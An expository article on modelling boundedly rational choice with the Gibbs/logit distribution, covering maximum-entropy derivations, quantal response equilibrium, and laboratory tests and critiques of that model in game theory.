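# Statistical-physics models of boundedly rational agents

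## The Gibbs distribution as a model of choice

Statistical-physics models of boundedly rational agents use the probability formulas of thermal physics to describe how people, firms or computer programs make decisions. A boundedly rational agent lacks the information, time or computing power to find the best option every time. It is still more likely to choose better options than worse ones, especially when more is at stake. Similarly, a molecule in a warm gas spends most of its time in low-energy states and some of it in higher ones. The Gibbs distribution is the formula for this behaviour, and economists, psychologists and computer scientists have used it to study laboratory games, the spread of opinions, market prices and game-playing AI.

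### Energy, temperature and the normalising sum

Ludwig Boltzmann worked out the formula in 1868 while studying gases, and Josiah Willard Gibbs gave it its general form in 1902, which is why it also goes by the name Boltzmann distribution. Take a system with n possible states, and write Eᵢ for the energy of state i. If the system exchanges heat with surroundings at temperature T, the probability of state i is

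pᵢ = exp(−Eᵢ/T) / Z, where Z = exp(−E₁/T) + … + exp(−Eₙ/T).

Here exp(x) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x, and T is in units of energy. (Physicists who prefer kelvins multiply T by a conversion factor, Boltzmann's constant.) The sum Z, which physicists call the partition function, makes the probabilities add up to one. It cancels out of any comparison between two states:

pᵢ/pⱼ = exp(−(Eᵢ − Eⱼ)/T).

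The relative odds of two states depend only on the energy gap between them relative to the temperature. A state one unit of energy above another is about 2.7 times less likely at T = 1 and about 150 times less likely at T = 0.2. At very high temperatures all states become equally likely, and as T falls towards zero the system settles into its lowest-energy state.

*Maximum Entropy Methods (MaxEnt)* derives the exponential by counting arrangements. A small system is in contact with a much larger environment, their total energy U is fixed, and every arrangement of the whole is equally likely. The probability that the small system is in a particular state with energy Eᵢ is therefore proportional to the number of arrangements the environment can have with the remaining energy, U − Eᵢ. This number is exp(S(U − Eᵢ)), where S is the logarithm of the count. Because Eᵢ is tiny next to U, S(U − Eᵢ)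 is very nearly S(U) − Eᵢ·S′(U), where S′ is the slope of S. The term S(U) is the same for every state and drops out, which leaves exp(−S′(U)·Eᵢ), or exp(−Eᵢ/T), since S′(U) is 1/T.

A person choosing between two jobs has no large reservoir of payoff to trade with, so this argument does not carry over to decisions. The formula has several other justifications in that setting.

### Jaynes's derivation

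In 1957 the physicist Edwin Jaynes derived the Gibbs distribution without assuming an environment. As a graduate student he had come across Claude Shannon's work on communication, which measures uncertainty with a quantity called entropy. The entropy of a probability distribution, H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, is zero when one outcome is certain and largest when all outcomes are equally likely. Holmes, in *Jaynes and the Principle of Maximum Entropy*, credits Jaynes with showing that Shannon's entropy and the entropy of thermodynamics follow from the same logic. Jaynes then proposed, as a general rule of inference, choosing the distribution with the largest entropy among all those that agree with what you know, since any other would build in information you do not have.

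Suppose that all you know about a system is its average energy U. The task is to maximise H while keeping Σ pᵢ = 1 and Σ pᵢEᵢ = U. Lagrange's method adds each constraint to the objective with an unknown multiplier, here α and β:

L = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ − α(Σ pᵢ − 1) − β(Σ pᵢEᵢ − U).

At the maximum, the derivative of L with respect to each pᵢ is zero:

−ln pᵢ − 1 − α − βEᵢ = 0, and so pᵢ = exp(−1 − α) · exp(−βEᵢ).

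The first factor is the same for every state, and since the probabilities sum to one, it must equal 1/Z, with Z = Σ exp(−βEⱼ). The result is the Gibbs distribution with β = 1/T. The average energy U determines β through U = −d(ln Z)/dβ. Because entropy is strictly concave, the maximum is unique.

The recipe works for any average, not just average energy. Jaynes (1968), in *Prior Probabilities*, applied it to an impurity atom that can sit at any of n sites in a crystal. X-ray data had shown a moderate preference for sites where a certain cosine is positive, with an average cosine of 0.3. Maximum entropy gives each site a probability proportional to exp(0.63 × cosine). Jaynes then used these probabilities to predict how often a neutron would bounce off the atom, and got 0.48. With no information about the site, the prediction would have been 0.50, so the X-ray result barely changes it. If the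 average cosine had been 0.95, the prediction would have dropped to 0.09.

This reasoning has two limits when applied to people. First, Jaynes pointed out that maximum entropy gives reliable predictions only for quantities on which the distribution has a sharp peak. Statistical mechanics works so well because physical systems have enormous numbers of states, which typically makes the relative width of the peak about one part in a trillion. One person's choice between two options has no such peak, so a probability of 0.73 is informative about the long-run frequency but nearly useless for predicting the next choice. Second, the derivation concerns what an observer should believe. It does not establish that the person being observed randomises in this way, although other theorists have interpreted the entropy term as the mental effort of deciding.

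### Payoff in place of energy

To turn the formula into a model of decisions, replace energy with minus the payoff, so that high payoffs play the part of low energies, and replace temperature with 1/λ:

pᵢ = exp(λuᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(λuⱼ),

where uᵢ is the expected payoff of option i. Economists call this rule logit choice, and in machine learning it is the softmax function. The parameter λ is the payoff responsiveness, that is, how strongly choice follows payoff.

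When two options have payoffs that differ by 1, the agent chooses the better one with probability 1/(1 + exp(−λ)). This is 0.50 at λ = 0, 0.73 at λ = 1 and 0.99 at λ = 5, and as λ grows without limit the agent becomes a perfect optimiser. The probability also depends on the payoff gap. At λ = 1, it is 0.95 for a gap of 3 and 0.52 for a gap of 0.1. Under this rule a mistake is less likely the more payoff it loses, which is much of the rule's appeal over simpler models where all mistakes are equally likely.

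Jaynes's result applies directly to choice. Logit choice is the most random way of choosing that achieves a given average payoff. Equivalently, it gives the highest average payoff for a given amount of randomness.

Adding the same amount to every payoff leaves the choice probabilities unchanged, because the common factor cancels. The agent picks the better option as often when the payoffs are 101 and 100 as when they are 1 and 0. This is harmless if u measures how much the agent values each option. If u is a sum of money, it is a substantive assumption, and a doubtful one for anyone who cares less about an extra dollar when a hundred are already guaranteed.

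### The same formula without physics

R. Duncan Luce, a psychologist, arrived at the rule in 1959 from an axiom about odds. The axiom holds that the odds of choosing one option over another stay the same whatever else is on the menu. Pick any option as a reference and let vᵢ stand for the odds of choosing i over it. The axiom makes these numbers valid for every menu, and since probabilities must add up to one,

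pᵢ = vᵢ / Σⱼ vⱼ.

Luce's axiom leaves open how v depends on the payoff u. If v = uᵏ, for instance, the odds depend on the ratio of two payoffs. If we further assume that the odds depend only on the difference between payoffs, v must be proportional to exp(λu), and Luce's rule becomes logit choice.

The economist Daniel McFadden took a different path, starting from the psychologist L. L. Thurstone's 1927 idea that people maximise a quantity that is partly random. Each option has a total value uᵢ + εᵢ, where ε is noise, and the person takes the option with the highest total. Thurstone used noise with a bell-curve distribution. McFadden used the Gumbel, or extreme-value, distribution, for which the probability that ε is at most x is exp(−exp(−λx)). This is one of the few shapes that the distribution of the largest of very many random draws can approach.

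With independent Gumbel noise the algebra is short. The probability density for option i having total value t while every other option falls below t is

λ exp(−λ(t − uᵢ)) · exp(−Σⱼ exp(−λ(t − uⱼ))).

With S = Σⱼ exp(λuⱼ) and the substitution w = exp(−λt), integrating over all t gives exp(λuᵢ) ∫₀^∞ exp(−Sw) dw = exp(λuᵢ)/S. This is again logit choice, with λ inversely proportional to the spread of the noise.

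Conversely, McFadden (1976) reported in *Quantal Choice Analysis* that if the noise terms are independent and share one distribution, only the Gumbel distribution (which McFadden called "Weibull") produces Luce's rule. Logit succeeded partly for practical reasons. Normally distributed noise gives no closed formula for three or more options, and McFadden judged the more general models with such noise impractical to estimate with more than four. Simulation methods later eased that problem, but by then logit was a standard tool. The rule's popularity is therefore only weak evidence that the noise in human choices follows a Gumbel distribution.

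The two traditions disagreed about the source of the randomness. According to *The Scientific Contributions of James Heckman and Daniel McFadden* (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2000), psychologists saw individual choice as random, while McFadden assumed that each person chooses deterministically and used the noise to represent what the analyst does not know about people and options. McFadden noted that the two views are formally equivalent, because one person who draws new tastes for every choice produces the same statistics as a population of people with fixed but different tastes who each choose once. A share of 0.73 for the better option might come from people who each choose it 73% of the time, or from a population in which 73% always prefer it and the rest always prefer the other. A good fit of the logit formula to pooled data is therefore not, by itself, evidence that anyone is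 boundedly rational. Observing the same person face the same choice repeatedly can help distinguish the two cases.

### Why values of λ do not travel

Payoffs enter the formula only through the product λu, so multiplying every payoff by a number s and dividing λ by s leaves every probability unchanged. For example, if a player takes the better of two options 99% of the time when it pays one dollar more, the fitted λ is about 5 with payoffs in dollars and about 0.05 with payoffs in cents, even though the behaviour is the same.

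Betancourt (2026), in *Discrete Choice Modeling*, calls this scale redundancy and shows that choice data cannot be used to separate the size of the payoffs from the size of the noise. If the payoffs are unknown, λ cannot be estimated. Bierlaire, in *Derivation of the logit model*, describes the usual response in transport research, which is to set λ to 1 and estimate how much travellers care about time and cost in those units. In laboratory games the experimenter knows the payoffs and can estimate λ, but its units are "per dollar" or "per point", so a λ of 2 from one game cannot be compared with a λ of 0.3 from another until both are on a common scale.

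Physics avoids the difficulty because a thermometer measures temperature independently of any particular system's energy levels. No such instrument exists for λ. One partial remedy is to multiply λ by the range of payoffs in the game, which gives a number without units. Some evidence suggests that this also better matches how people behave. The economist Nathaniel Wilcox found that choices are consistent across tasks when the range of possible outcomes is the same.

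Changing the stakes is different from changing the units. If an experimenter pays five times as much and λ stays at 1 per dollar, a one-dollar gap becomes a five-dollar gap and the better option's predicted share rises from 0.73 to 0.99. Whether people respond this way is an empirical question.

### The red bus and the blue bus

In 1960 the economist Gerard Debreu pointed out an awkward consequence of Luce's axiom. In the usual telling, a commuter is equally likely to drive or to take a blue bus, and the bus company then adds a second bus that is identical except for its red paint. Intuitively, the car should keep its share of one half, and the two buses should split the other half. But under the axiom the odds of car against blue bus stay at one to one, and the odds of red against blue are also one to one, so each option gets a third. In Betancourt's general version, where the odds of car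 against bus start at r to 1, the car's share falls from r/(r + 1) to r/(r + 2). That would be reasonable if the extra bus shortened the wait, but not if the two buses offer the same ride.

McFadden's version has a pony and two bicycles that differ only in colour. People who are evenly split between a pony and a bicycle should choose the pony half the time and each bicycle a quarter of the time. McFadden concluded that any model that gives each option a single average score and ignores how similar the options are will have the same problem, whatever its exact formula. The fault is easy to miss because, as Betancourt points out, observations from a single menu cannot show how choices would change with the menu. A logit model can therefore fit such data perfectly and still fail when somebody adds an option.

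The standard fix is the nested logit model, which groups similar options and applies the formula twice, first between groups and then within them. Bierlaire's *Nested logit* gives the pair of buses a joint value equal to the value of one bus plus (ln 2)/μ, where μ is the payoff responsiveness for the choice between the two buses. If μ equals the responsiveness λ at the upper level, the pair has twice the weight of one bus and the car's probability returns to one third. If μ is very large, meaning the buses have almost no unobserved differences, the added term is close to zero and the car's probability stays close to one half.

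The double counting is correct in physics, because two states with the same energy are distinct and a system spends twice as long in the pair as in either one. In a model of choice, however, the modeller draws up the list of options. Splitting one action into two labels changes what logit choice predicts, and in a game it may change the forecast for every player.

### When payoffs depend on someone else

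In the cases so far each option has a payoff of its own. In a game, the payoff of an action depends on what others do. Matching pennies is about the simplest example. Two players each show heads or tails; Row wins a point from Column if the coins match, and Column wins a point from Row if they differ. A payoff matrix lists the results, with Row's payoff first in each cell:

| | Column shows heads | Column shows tails |
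|---|---|---|
| **Row shows heads** | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| **Row shows tails** | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

No fixed pair of actions is stable, since the loser would rather have shown the other side. Players can do better by randomising. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over a player's actions, and a Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing only their own. Suppose Column shows heads with probability q. Row then expects q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1 from heads and 1 − 2q from tails. Unless q is one half, one action has a higher expected payoff, so Row should always play it, and Column should then always show the other side. In the only equilibrium, both players show heads half the time.

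If Column shows heads 60% of the time, Row expects 0.2 from heads and −0.2 from tails. A perfect optimiser would always show heads, while a logit player with λ = 1 would show heads about 60% of the time. Column then responds to Row's mixture, and Row responds to Column's. In a quantal response equilibrium, each player's mixture is a noisy response to the other's actual mixture. In matching pennies this equilibrium is the same as the Nash equilibrium, because both actions have the same expected payoff when the opponent plays fifty-fifty, so logit choice gives fifty-fifty for every value of λ. Long-run frequencies at this equilibrium therefore don't show how closely the players follow payoffs.

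## Laboratory games: quantal response equilibrium and its tests

In matching pennies with lopsided stakes, careful and careless players no longer choose heads and tails with the same long-run frequencies. Economists mostly predict careless players' choices with the quantal response equilibrium (QRE), which Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey of the California Institute of Technology proposed in 1995.

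### A fixed point of noisy responses

McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, dealt with games that fit in a payoff table, where everyone moves at once. Let σ stand for the whole collection of mixed strategies, one per player. Given σ, every action j of every player i has an expected payoff uᵢⱼ(σ), and logit choice turns these payoffs back into probabilities. In equilibrium, the probabilities that come out are the ones that went in:

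σᵢⱼ = exp(λuᵢⱼ(σ)) / Σₖ exp(λuᵢₖ(σ)), for every player i and action j.

Such a σ is a fixed point. A Nash equilibrium is also a fixed point, with exact best responses instead of noisy ones. The logit rule is the usual choice, but any smooth noisy rule yields its own QRE. In every QRE, players choose noisily but forecast one another correctly on average.

Every finite game has at least one logit QRE. The set of mixed strategy profiles σ is closed, bounded, and convex, and the logit response maps it continuously into itself. By Brouwer's theorem, this map has a fixed point, which is a logit QRE. Best responses can jump from one action to another, so the corresponding proof for Nash equilibrium takes more work.

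At λ = 0 everyone picks uniformly at random and there is exactly one equilibrium. As λ grows without limit, the probability of any action whose payoff is lower than another's by some fixed amount falls to zero, so any limit of the equilibria must be a Nash equilibrium. Many games also have Nash equilibria that no sequence of logit equilibria approaches. McKelvey and Palfrey also showed that in almost every game one continuous path of solutions leads from the uniform point at λ = 0 to a single Nash equilibrium. Later writers call this path the principal branch.

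A game from Goeree, Holt and Palfrey's *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science* (2018) shows how the branch selects an equilibrium. Two partners each choose high or low effort, and the lower of the two efforts determines what both receive. If the other partner chooses high effort with probability p, switching from low to high raises a player's expected payoff by p − 0.4. Both choosing high and both choosing low are Nash equilibria. The logit condition is p = 1/(1 + exp(−λ(p − 0.4))), which at λ = 10 has three solutions, at about 0.02, 0.33 and 0.998. The branch starts at p = 0.5, where high effort has an advantage of 0.1. As λ rises from zero, p rises above 0.5, which increases that advantage, so the branch leads to the high-effort equilibrium. With a third partner, the gain becomes p² − 0.4, which is negative at p = 0.5, so the branch leads to low effort. Larger laboratory groups also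 find high effort harder to sustain. However, the branch is a mathematical construction, and real players need not start out random and gradually become more responsive.

### Asymmetric matching pennies, step by step

Now let Row earn 9 when the players match on one side and 1 when they match on the other, while Column earns 1 for any mismatch:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 9, 0 | 0, 1 |
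| **Down** | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

If Row plays Up with probability u and Column plays Left with probability l, Row expects 9l from Up and 1 − l from Down, while Column expects 1 − u from Left and u from Right. Row's expected payoffs are equal at l = 0.1 and Column's at u = 0.5, so in the only Nash equilibrium Row plays Up half the time and Column plays Left a tenth of the time.

With logit players at λ = 1 the two conditions are

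u = 1/(1 + exp(−(10l − 1))) and l = 1/(1 + exp(2u − 1)).

One way to solve them is to guess l, work out Row's response, work out Column's response to that, and repeat. Starting from l = 0.5:

| Round | Up | Left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.982 | 0.276 |
| 2 | 0.853 | 0.330 |
| 3 | 0.909 | 0.306 |
| 4 | 0.887 | 0.316 |
| 5 | 0.896 | 0.312 |

The numbers settle at Up 0.894 and Left 0.313. There Up pays Row 2.81 on average against 0.69 for Down, and a gap of 2.13 gives Up odds of about 8.4 to 1, which is 0.894 again. (The method is fragile. At λ = 3 each correction overshoots by more than the last and the numbers end up cycling, although an equilibrium exists.) Solving for other values of λ gives:

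| λ | Up | Left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.89 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.15 |
| 10 | 0.61 | 0.10 |
| infinite | 0.50 | 0.10 |

In a QRE, Row plays Up half the time at both extremes of noise and far more often in between. The Nash prediction for Row doesn't depend on Row's own payoffs. Row's mixture only has to keep Column indifferent, so changing the 9 to 900 leaves the probability of Up at one half. Few people find this believable as a description of behaviour. In a QRE, Row mixes because of noise, so a bigger prize on Up makes Row choose it more often. Column responds by choosing Left less often, which reduces the effect without eliminating it. If real players respond to their own prizes, QRE has an advantage over Nash here, and several experimenters have tested whether they do.

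### Ochs's experiment and the 1995 fits

Jack Ochs ran this game in 1995 with Row's large prize set at 1, 4 or 9. *Risk Averse Behavior in Generalized Matching Pennies Games* (Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, 2002) describes the design. Sixteen people played each version for 56 to 64 rounds, in fixed roles against randomly drawn opponents. In Nash equilibrium, Row chooses Up half the time in all three versions, but Row players chose Up more often the larger the prize.

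McKelvey and Palfrey fitted logit QRE to these data by maximum likelihood, choosing the λ that makes the observed choices most probable. Turocy's *Doing statistical game theory* (2016) repeats the calculation for the version with a prize of 4, where the Nash equilibrium probabilities are 0.50 for Up and 0.20 for Left. λ is measured per US cent at 1982 prices.

| Rounds | Up, observed | Up, fitted | Left, observed | Left, fitted | λ |
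|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 0.527 | 0.616 | 0.366 | 0.383 | 1.85 |
| 17–32 | 0.573 | 0.610 | 0.393 | 0.405 | 1.57 |
| 33–48 | 0.610 | 0.614 | 0.302 | 0.301 | 3.31 |
| 49–52 | 0.455 | 0.500 | 0.285 | 0.200 | effectively infinite |

Turocy reproduced the published λ values but not the published log-likelihood, which differs from his by a factor of about 1.6. A different count of observations would change the log-likelihood in this way without changing λ.

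The fit is excellent in the third block and poor in the first, where Row plays Up much less than the model requires. In the last block, Column chose Left 28.5% of the time, so the average payoff was 1.14 for Up and 0.72 for Down, yet Row chose Up less than half the time. No logit QRE has that property, so the estimator chose the closest one, which is the Nash equilibrium. The infinite λ for that block is therefore not evidence that the players suddenly became perfectly rational. A second method, which computes expected payoffs from the observed frequencies and then fits λ, gives λ = 0 for the same four rounds. With so few rounds, neither estimate means much.

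Even with more data, λ is hard to estimate precisely. Turocy simulated 100 experiments of 50 plays each with a true λ of 1.5. The maximum-likelihood estimates averaged 1.50 but ranged from 0 to 5.17. A rise in the fitted λ from 1.57 to 3.31 may reflect learning, and λ often changes with experience in McKelvey and Palfrey's data sets, but such estimates are very noisy.

Fitting a single λ to all three versions of Ochs's game reveals a more systematic error. Goeree and colleagues found that the logit equilibrium correctly predicts the direction in which people respond to their own large prize but overstates the size of the response.

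### Games that people play once

Ochs's subjects had dozens of rounds to learn. In 2001 Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt published results for games that each subject played once, including a matching pennies game in which Column earned 80 cents for a mismatch and 40 cents for a match. Row earned 80 cents for matching on Bottom-Right, 40 cents for a mismatch, and 80, 320 or 44 cents for matching on Top-Left, depending on the version. In Nash equilibrium, Row again chooses Top half the time in every version.

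| Row's Top-Left prize | Top, observed | Left, observed | Left, Nash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 cents | 48% | 48% | 50% |
| 320 cents | 96% | 16% | 12.5% |
| 44 cents | 8% | 80% | 91% |

Play in the symmetric version is almost exactly Nash. Changing one of Row's payoffs to 320 or 44 cents moves play away from Nash in the direction QRE predicts, but the observed shifts are larger than it predicts. Under the logit conditions for these payoffs, no value of λ takes Top above about 85% in the 320-cent game or below about 35% in the 44-cent game. With 25 people in each role, chance could explain why 24 chose Top instead of 21 in the 320-cent game, but it is unlikely to explain why two chose Top instead of nine in the 44-cent game. Players may also forecast one another poorly in a game played once, and QRE does not model that error.

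### The centipede game

McKelvey and Palfrey covered games with several moves in *Quantal Response Equilibria for Extensive Form Games* (1998), using what they called agent quantal response equilibrium. It treats each decision point as if a separate agent of the player handled it, with fresh noise. Players moving early therefore account for noise in later moves, including their own. The calculation runs backwards from the last move.

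Their running example was the centipede game, which they had tested in the laboratory in 1992. Two players alternate, and at each turn the mover either takes the larger of two piles of money and ends the game or passes, which doubles both piles and swaps who gets the larger. In the four-move version, player 1 can take 40 cents on the first move, leaving 10 for player 2. After one pass player 2 can take 80 and leave 20, then player 1 can take 160 and leave 40, then player 2 can take 320 and leave 80. If both players pass every time, player 1 gets 640 and player 2 gets 160.

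On the last move, taking pays player 2 twice as much as passing, so player 2 should take. Foreseeing this, player 1 should take one move earlier, and so on back to the start. In every Nash equilibrium, player 1 takes on the first move. In the experiment, player 1 did so only 7% of the time.

Goeree and colleagues analyze a noisy version that uses a power rule instead of logit, making the probability of an action proportional to its expected payoff raised to the power λ. With λ = 1.16, the last mover takes with probability 320^1.16/(320^1.16 + 160^1.16) = 0.69. At the third move, Player 1 compares a sure 160 from taking with an expected payoff of 0.69 × 80 + 0.31 × 640, or about 253, from passing, and takes with probability 0.37. By the same method, the probability of taking is 0.27 at the second move and 0.16 at the first.

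| Move | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four moves, observed | 0.07 | 0.38 | 0.64 | 0.75 | | |
| Four moves, fitted | 0.16 | 0.27 | 0.37 | 0.69 | | |
| Six moves, observed | 0.007 | 0.065 | 0.21 | 0.53 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| Six moves, fitted | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.27 | 0.37 | 0.69 |

The model explains early passing by the chance that the other player will later make a mistake, which is high enough to make passing the better choice. It also reproduces the rise in taking as the end approaches, but its predicted rates of taking are far off, by 27 percentage points at the third move of the short game and 36 at the fifth move of the long one.

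Under logit, doubling all payoffs has the same effect as doubling λ, so behaviour should become much sharper as the piles grow. A logit player who takes 75% of the time on the last move has a λ of about 0.007 when payoffs are measured in cents. Using the same λ for the earlier moves gives a 34% chance of taking on the first move, nearly five times the observed rate. The power rule avoids this problem because it depends only on ratios of payoffs, but it fails when payoffs are negative. The data thus favour noise that scales with the stakes over the constant noise assumed by logit with a fixed λ.

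### Twelve games and a dispute over the arithmetic

The largest direct comparison with rival theories comes from Selten and Chmura (2008), in *Stationary concepts for experimental 2x2-games*. They ran twelve two-by-two games whose only Nash equilibrium is mixed. In six of them the players' payoffs always add up to the same total, and twelve independent groups played each of these. Six groups played each of the other six games. The contest was between Nash equilibrium, QRE and three newer ideas:

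- In action-sampling equilibrium, players look at a small sample of opponents' past actions and choose the best reply to it.
- In payoff-sampling equilibrium, players try each of their own actions a few times and choose the one that earned most.
- In impulse balance equilibrium, players feel a pull towards whichever action would have paid more last time, with losses counting double, and the pulls in both directions cancel on average.

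The 2008 ranking put QRE fourth of five, ahead of only Nash equilibrium. Brunner, Camerer and Goeree (2011), in *Stationary Concepts for Experimental 2 X 2 Games*, reanalysed the data and found computational errors. With these corrected, Nash clearly fits worst and the other four theories fit about equally well. They also noticed that impulse balance already includes loss aversion, and that the other non-Nash theories fit better than it does when loss aversion is added to them too. Selten, Chmura and Goerg (2011), in a reply with the same title, accepted the corrections but still concluded that both sampling theories outperform QRE.

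Both sides agree that Nash equilibrium fits the data worse than the alternatives. Because those alternatives fit almost equally well, the data give little support to logit choice in particular. A player who best-responds perfectly to a small sample makes mistakes because of poor information, while a logit player knows the average payoffs exactly but makes mistakes in choosing. In two-by-two games, both kinds of player choose each action with similar frequencies.

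### How large is λ?

Multiplying λ by the range of payoffs makes estimates comparable across games. For the first 48 rounds of Ochs's prize-of-4 game, the result is between 1.7 and 3.7. The 1995 fits also covered a four-action game that Barry O'Neill ran in 1987 and a five-action game that Amnon Rapoport and Richard Boebel ran in 1992. Typical estimates for these, on the same scale, are about 12 and 3, respectively.

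All of these assume that subjects care only about their average winnings. Goeree and colleagues designed a game to test that assumption. Each player had a safe action and a risky one. Column's safe action, Left, paid 160 or 200, and the risky one, Right, paid 10 or 370. They proved that if players are indifferent to risk, every QRE has Column choosing Right at least half the time. Six groups of 10 to 12 people played ten rounds each, and Column chose Right only 35% of the time, although Right paid about 201 on average and Left about 181. Left was more popular in all six groups.

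So they added risk aversion, letting a payoff x be worth x^(1−r) to the player, and rescaled these values to run from 0 to 1. The results for three sets of experiments were:

| Experiments | Risk aversion r | λ on the 0–1 scale |
|---|---|---|
| Game with safe and risky actions | 0.44 | about 7 |
| Four games of McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber | 0.43 | about 24 |
| Ochs's three games | 0.42 | about 100 |

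Estimated risk aversion hardly varies. At r = 0.43, a prize of 9 is worth only 3.5 times as much as a prize of 1, which explains why people underreact to the larger prize. The same subjects' choices between lotteries gave an estimate of 0.31, and the model with that value also came close to the data from the safe-and-risky game. These results are good reasons to believe the correction for risk aversion is real.

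Responsiveness, however, varies about fifteenfold within this table and from about 2 to 100 across all the estimates. At a normalised λ of 3, an action that is better by a tenth of the payoff range is favoured by odds of about 1.35 to 1. At 100, the odds are about 22,000 to 1. Ochs's data give estimates near both ends of this range, depending on the utility the modeller assigns to money. In these studies, λ does not measure a stable trait that people carry from game to game.

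### Noise that can fit anything

Many researchers had fitted QRE to laboratory games, compared the fitted and observed frequencies by eye, and taken the close match as strong support. Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007) raised a more basic objection in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* by proving that QRE in its general form can match any behaviour in any normal-form game, provided that every action has some positive probability.

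The general form of quantal response equilibrium adds noise to each payoff, as McFadden did, but does not require the noise terms to be independent draws from a single Gumbel distribution. Haile and colleagues assumed either that the noise terms were independent or that they had the same distribution, but not both, and always assumed that they had mean zero.

The proof starts from the observed frequencies, which determine the expected payoff of every action. Suppose that, against the others' observed play, action A is worth 1 to a player and action B is worth 2, yet the player chose A 90% of the time. *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, 2005) gives a simple way to construct noise that produces this frequency. B gets no noise, and A gets noise of +2 with probability 0.9 and −18 with probability 0.1, which averages zero. A's total is then 3 with probability 0.9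 and −17 otherwise, so it exceeds B's 2 exactly 90% of the time. Noise values of +2 with probability p and −2p/(1 − p) with probability 1 − p match any other frequency p.

In that version, the noise terms for the two actions are independent but have different distributions. The same choice probabilities can arise when the noise terms are dependent but have the same distribution. Let the noise on B be uniformly distributed over an interval of length 20, and let the noise on A be the noise on B plus 2, with values past the top of the interval re-entering at the bottom. The noise on A then exceeds the noise on B by 2 with 90% probability, so the player again picks the worse action 90% of the time.

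Repeating the construction for every player makes each player's observed behaviour a noisy response to the others' observed behaviour, which is the definition of a QRE. Haile and colleagues extend the argument to any number of actions.

A good fit in one game, even over thousands of rounds, is evidence about behaviour only to the extent that the assumptions about noise rule out some patterns of play. How much logit rules out depends on the game. With three actions per player and one λ, all possible equilibria lie on curves in a four-dimensional space, and most patterns of play are far from them. Logit excludes much less in a symmetric prisoner's dilemma, where a logit QRE can match any rate of cooperation below one half. Haile and colleagues recommend computing the range of possible predictions before judging the fit. Part of the improvement over Nash is also automatic, because QRE predicts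 Nash play at infinite λ, so adjusting λ can hardly make the fit worse.

Many studies gave the model more freedom by fitting a new λ for each set of payoffs. When researchers have kept λ fixed across games, the model has often done badly, and the best-fitting λ tends to change with the size of the payoffs, as it did in the centipede game.

### Regular QRE

Goeree, Holt and Palfrey replied that nobody uses QRE with such contrived noise, and they set out what a sensible noisy response should look like. A regular QRE is a fixed point of response functions that satisfy four axioms:

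- Interiority: every action has a positive probability.
- Continuity: probabilities change smoothly with expected payoffs.
- Responsiveness: if an action's expected payoff rises and the others stay put, its probability rises.
- Monotonicity: an action with a higher expected payoff is more likely than one with a lower expected payoff.

Monotonicity excludes the constructions in the proof because it forbids choosing the worse action 90% of the time. It holds whenever the noise terms are interchangeable, meaning that swapping the labels of the actions changes nothing, as with independent draws from one distribution. Ordinary noise can also violate monotonicity. For example, if three options are worth 1, 2 and 3, and the first has normally distributed noise with variance 10 while the others have almost none, a player picks the worst option about a quarter of the time and the middle one almost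 never.

The axioms restrict play even without a formula for the noise. In the game with a prize of 9, if Column chooses Left more than 10% of the time, Up pays more, so Row must choose it more than half the time. Right then pays more for Column, so Column must choose Left less than half the time. If Column instead chose Left less than 10% of the time, the same reasoning would require Left more than half the time, a contradiction. Every regular QRE therefore has a probability of at least 0.5 for Up and between 0.1 and 0.5 for Left, a rectangle covering a fifth of all possible outcomes. A result outside a game's rectangle, such as the last four rounds of Ochs's prize-of-4 game, counts against the theory. Goeree and Holt's one-shot results fall inside the rectangles for their games, even though logit with one λ could not produce them.

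The axioms also imply that a bigger prize for Row raises Row's own probability of Up and lowers Column's probability of Left. Row's probability of Up rises with Column's probability of Left, and Column's probability of Left falls as Up becomes more likely, so the two response curves cross exactly once. The bigger prize shifts Row's curve towards Up but does not move Column's, so the crossing moves along Column's curve.

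Haile and colleagues accepted that the axioms are testable but pointed to an assumption in one of them, responsiveness. This axiom compares behaviour in two games, so it follows from a theory of noisy payoffs only if the noise has the same distribution in both. The fitted values of λ suggest that the distribution often differs.

### Tests across several games

Melo, Pogorelskiy and Shum (2016), in *Testing the Quantal Response Hypothesis*, developed a test that needs no formula for the noise, only the assumption that its distribution stays the same from game to game. It uses the fact that the choice probabilities in such a model are the slopes of a convex function of the payoffs. For logit, the function is (1/λ) ln Σ exp(λuⱼ), and its slope in the direction of uⱼ is the logit probability of action j. A convex function lies above its tangents. Writing down that inequality once from each of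 two games and adding the results gives

Σⱼ (p′ⱼ − pⱼ)(u′ⱼ − uⱼ) ≥ 0,

where p and u are the probabilities and expected payoffs in one game and p′ and u′ those in the other. Probability has to move, on the whole, towards actions whose payoffs went up. Similar inequalities hold for any cycle of three or more games.

In Goeree and Holt's one-shot games, when the prize rises from 80 to 320 cents, Row's expected payoff rises by 25.6 cents for Top and 12.8 cents for Bottom, given Column's observed choices. The share choosing Top rises by 0.48, so the share choosing Bottom falls by the same amount. Multiplying each change in share by the change in payoff and adding the results gives 0.48 × 25.6 − 0.48 × 12.8, or about 6, so this pair of games passes the test.

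Melo and colleagues applied the full set of inequalities to a series of asymmetric matching pennies games. The data pooled over all subjects failed the test, although more than half of the subjects passed individually. Many people may respond noisily but sensibly to payoffs, yet differ too much for a single model to describe them all. Each person may also make too few choices for the test to detect a violation. Both explanations are probably true, and the result gives little support to studies that fit one λ to a whole session.

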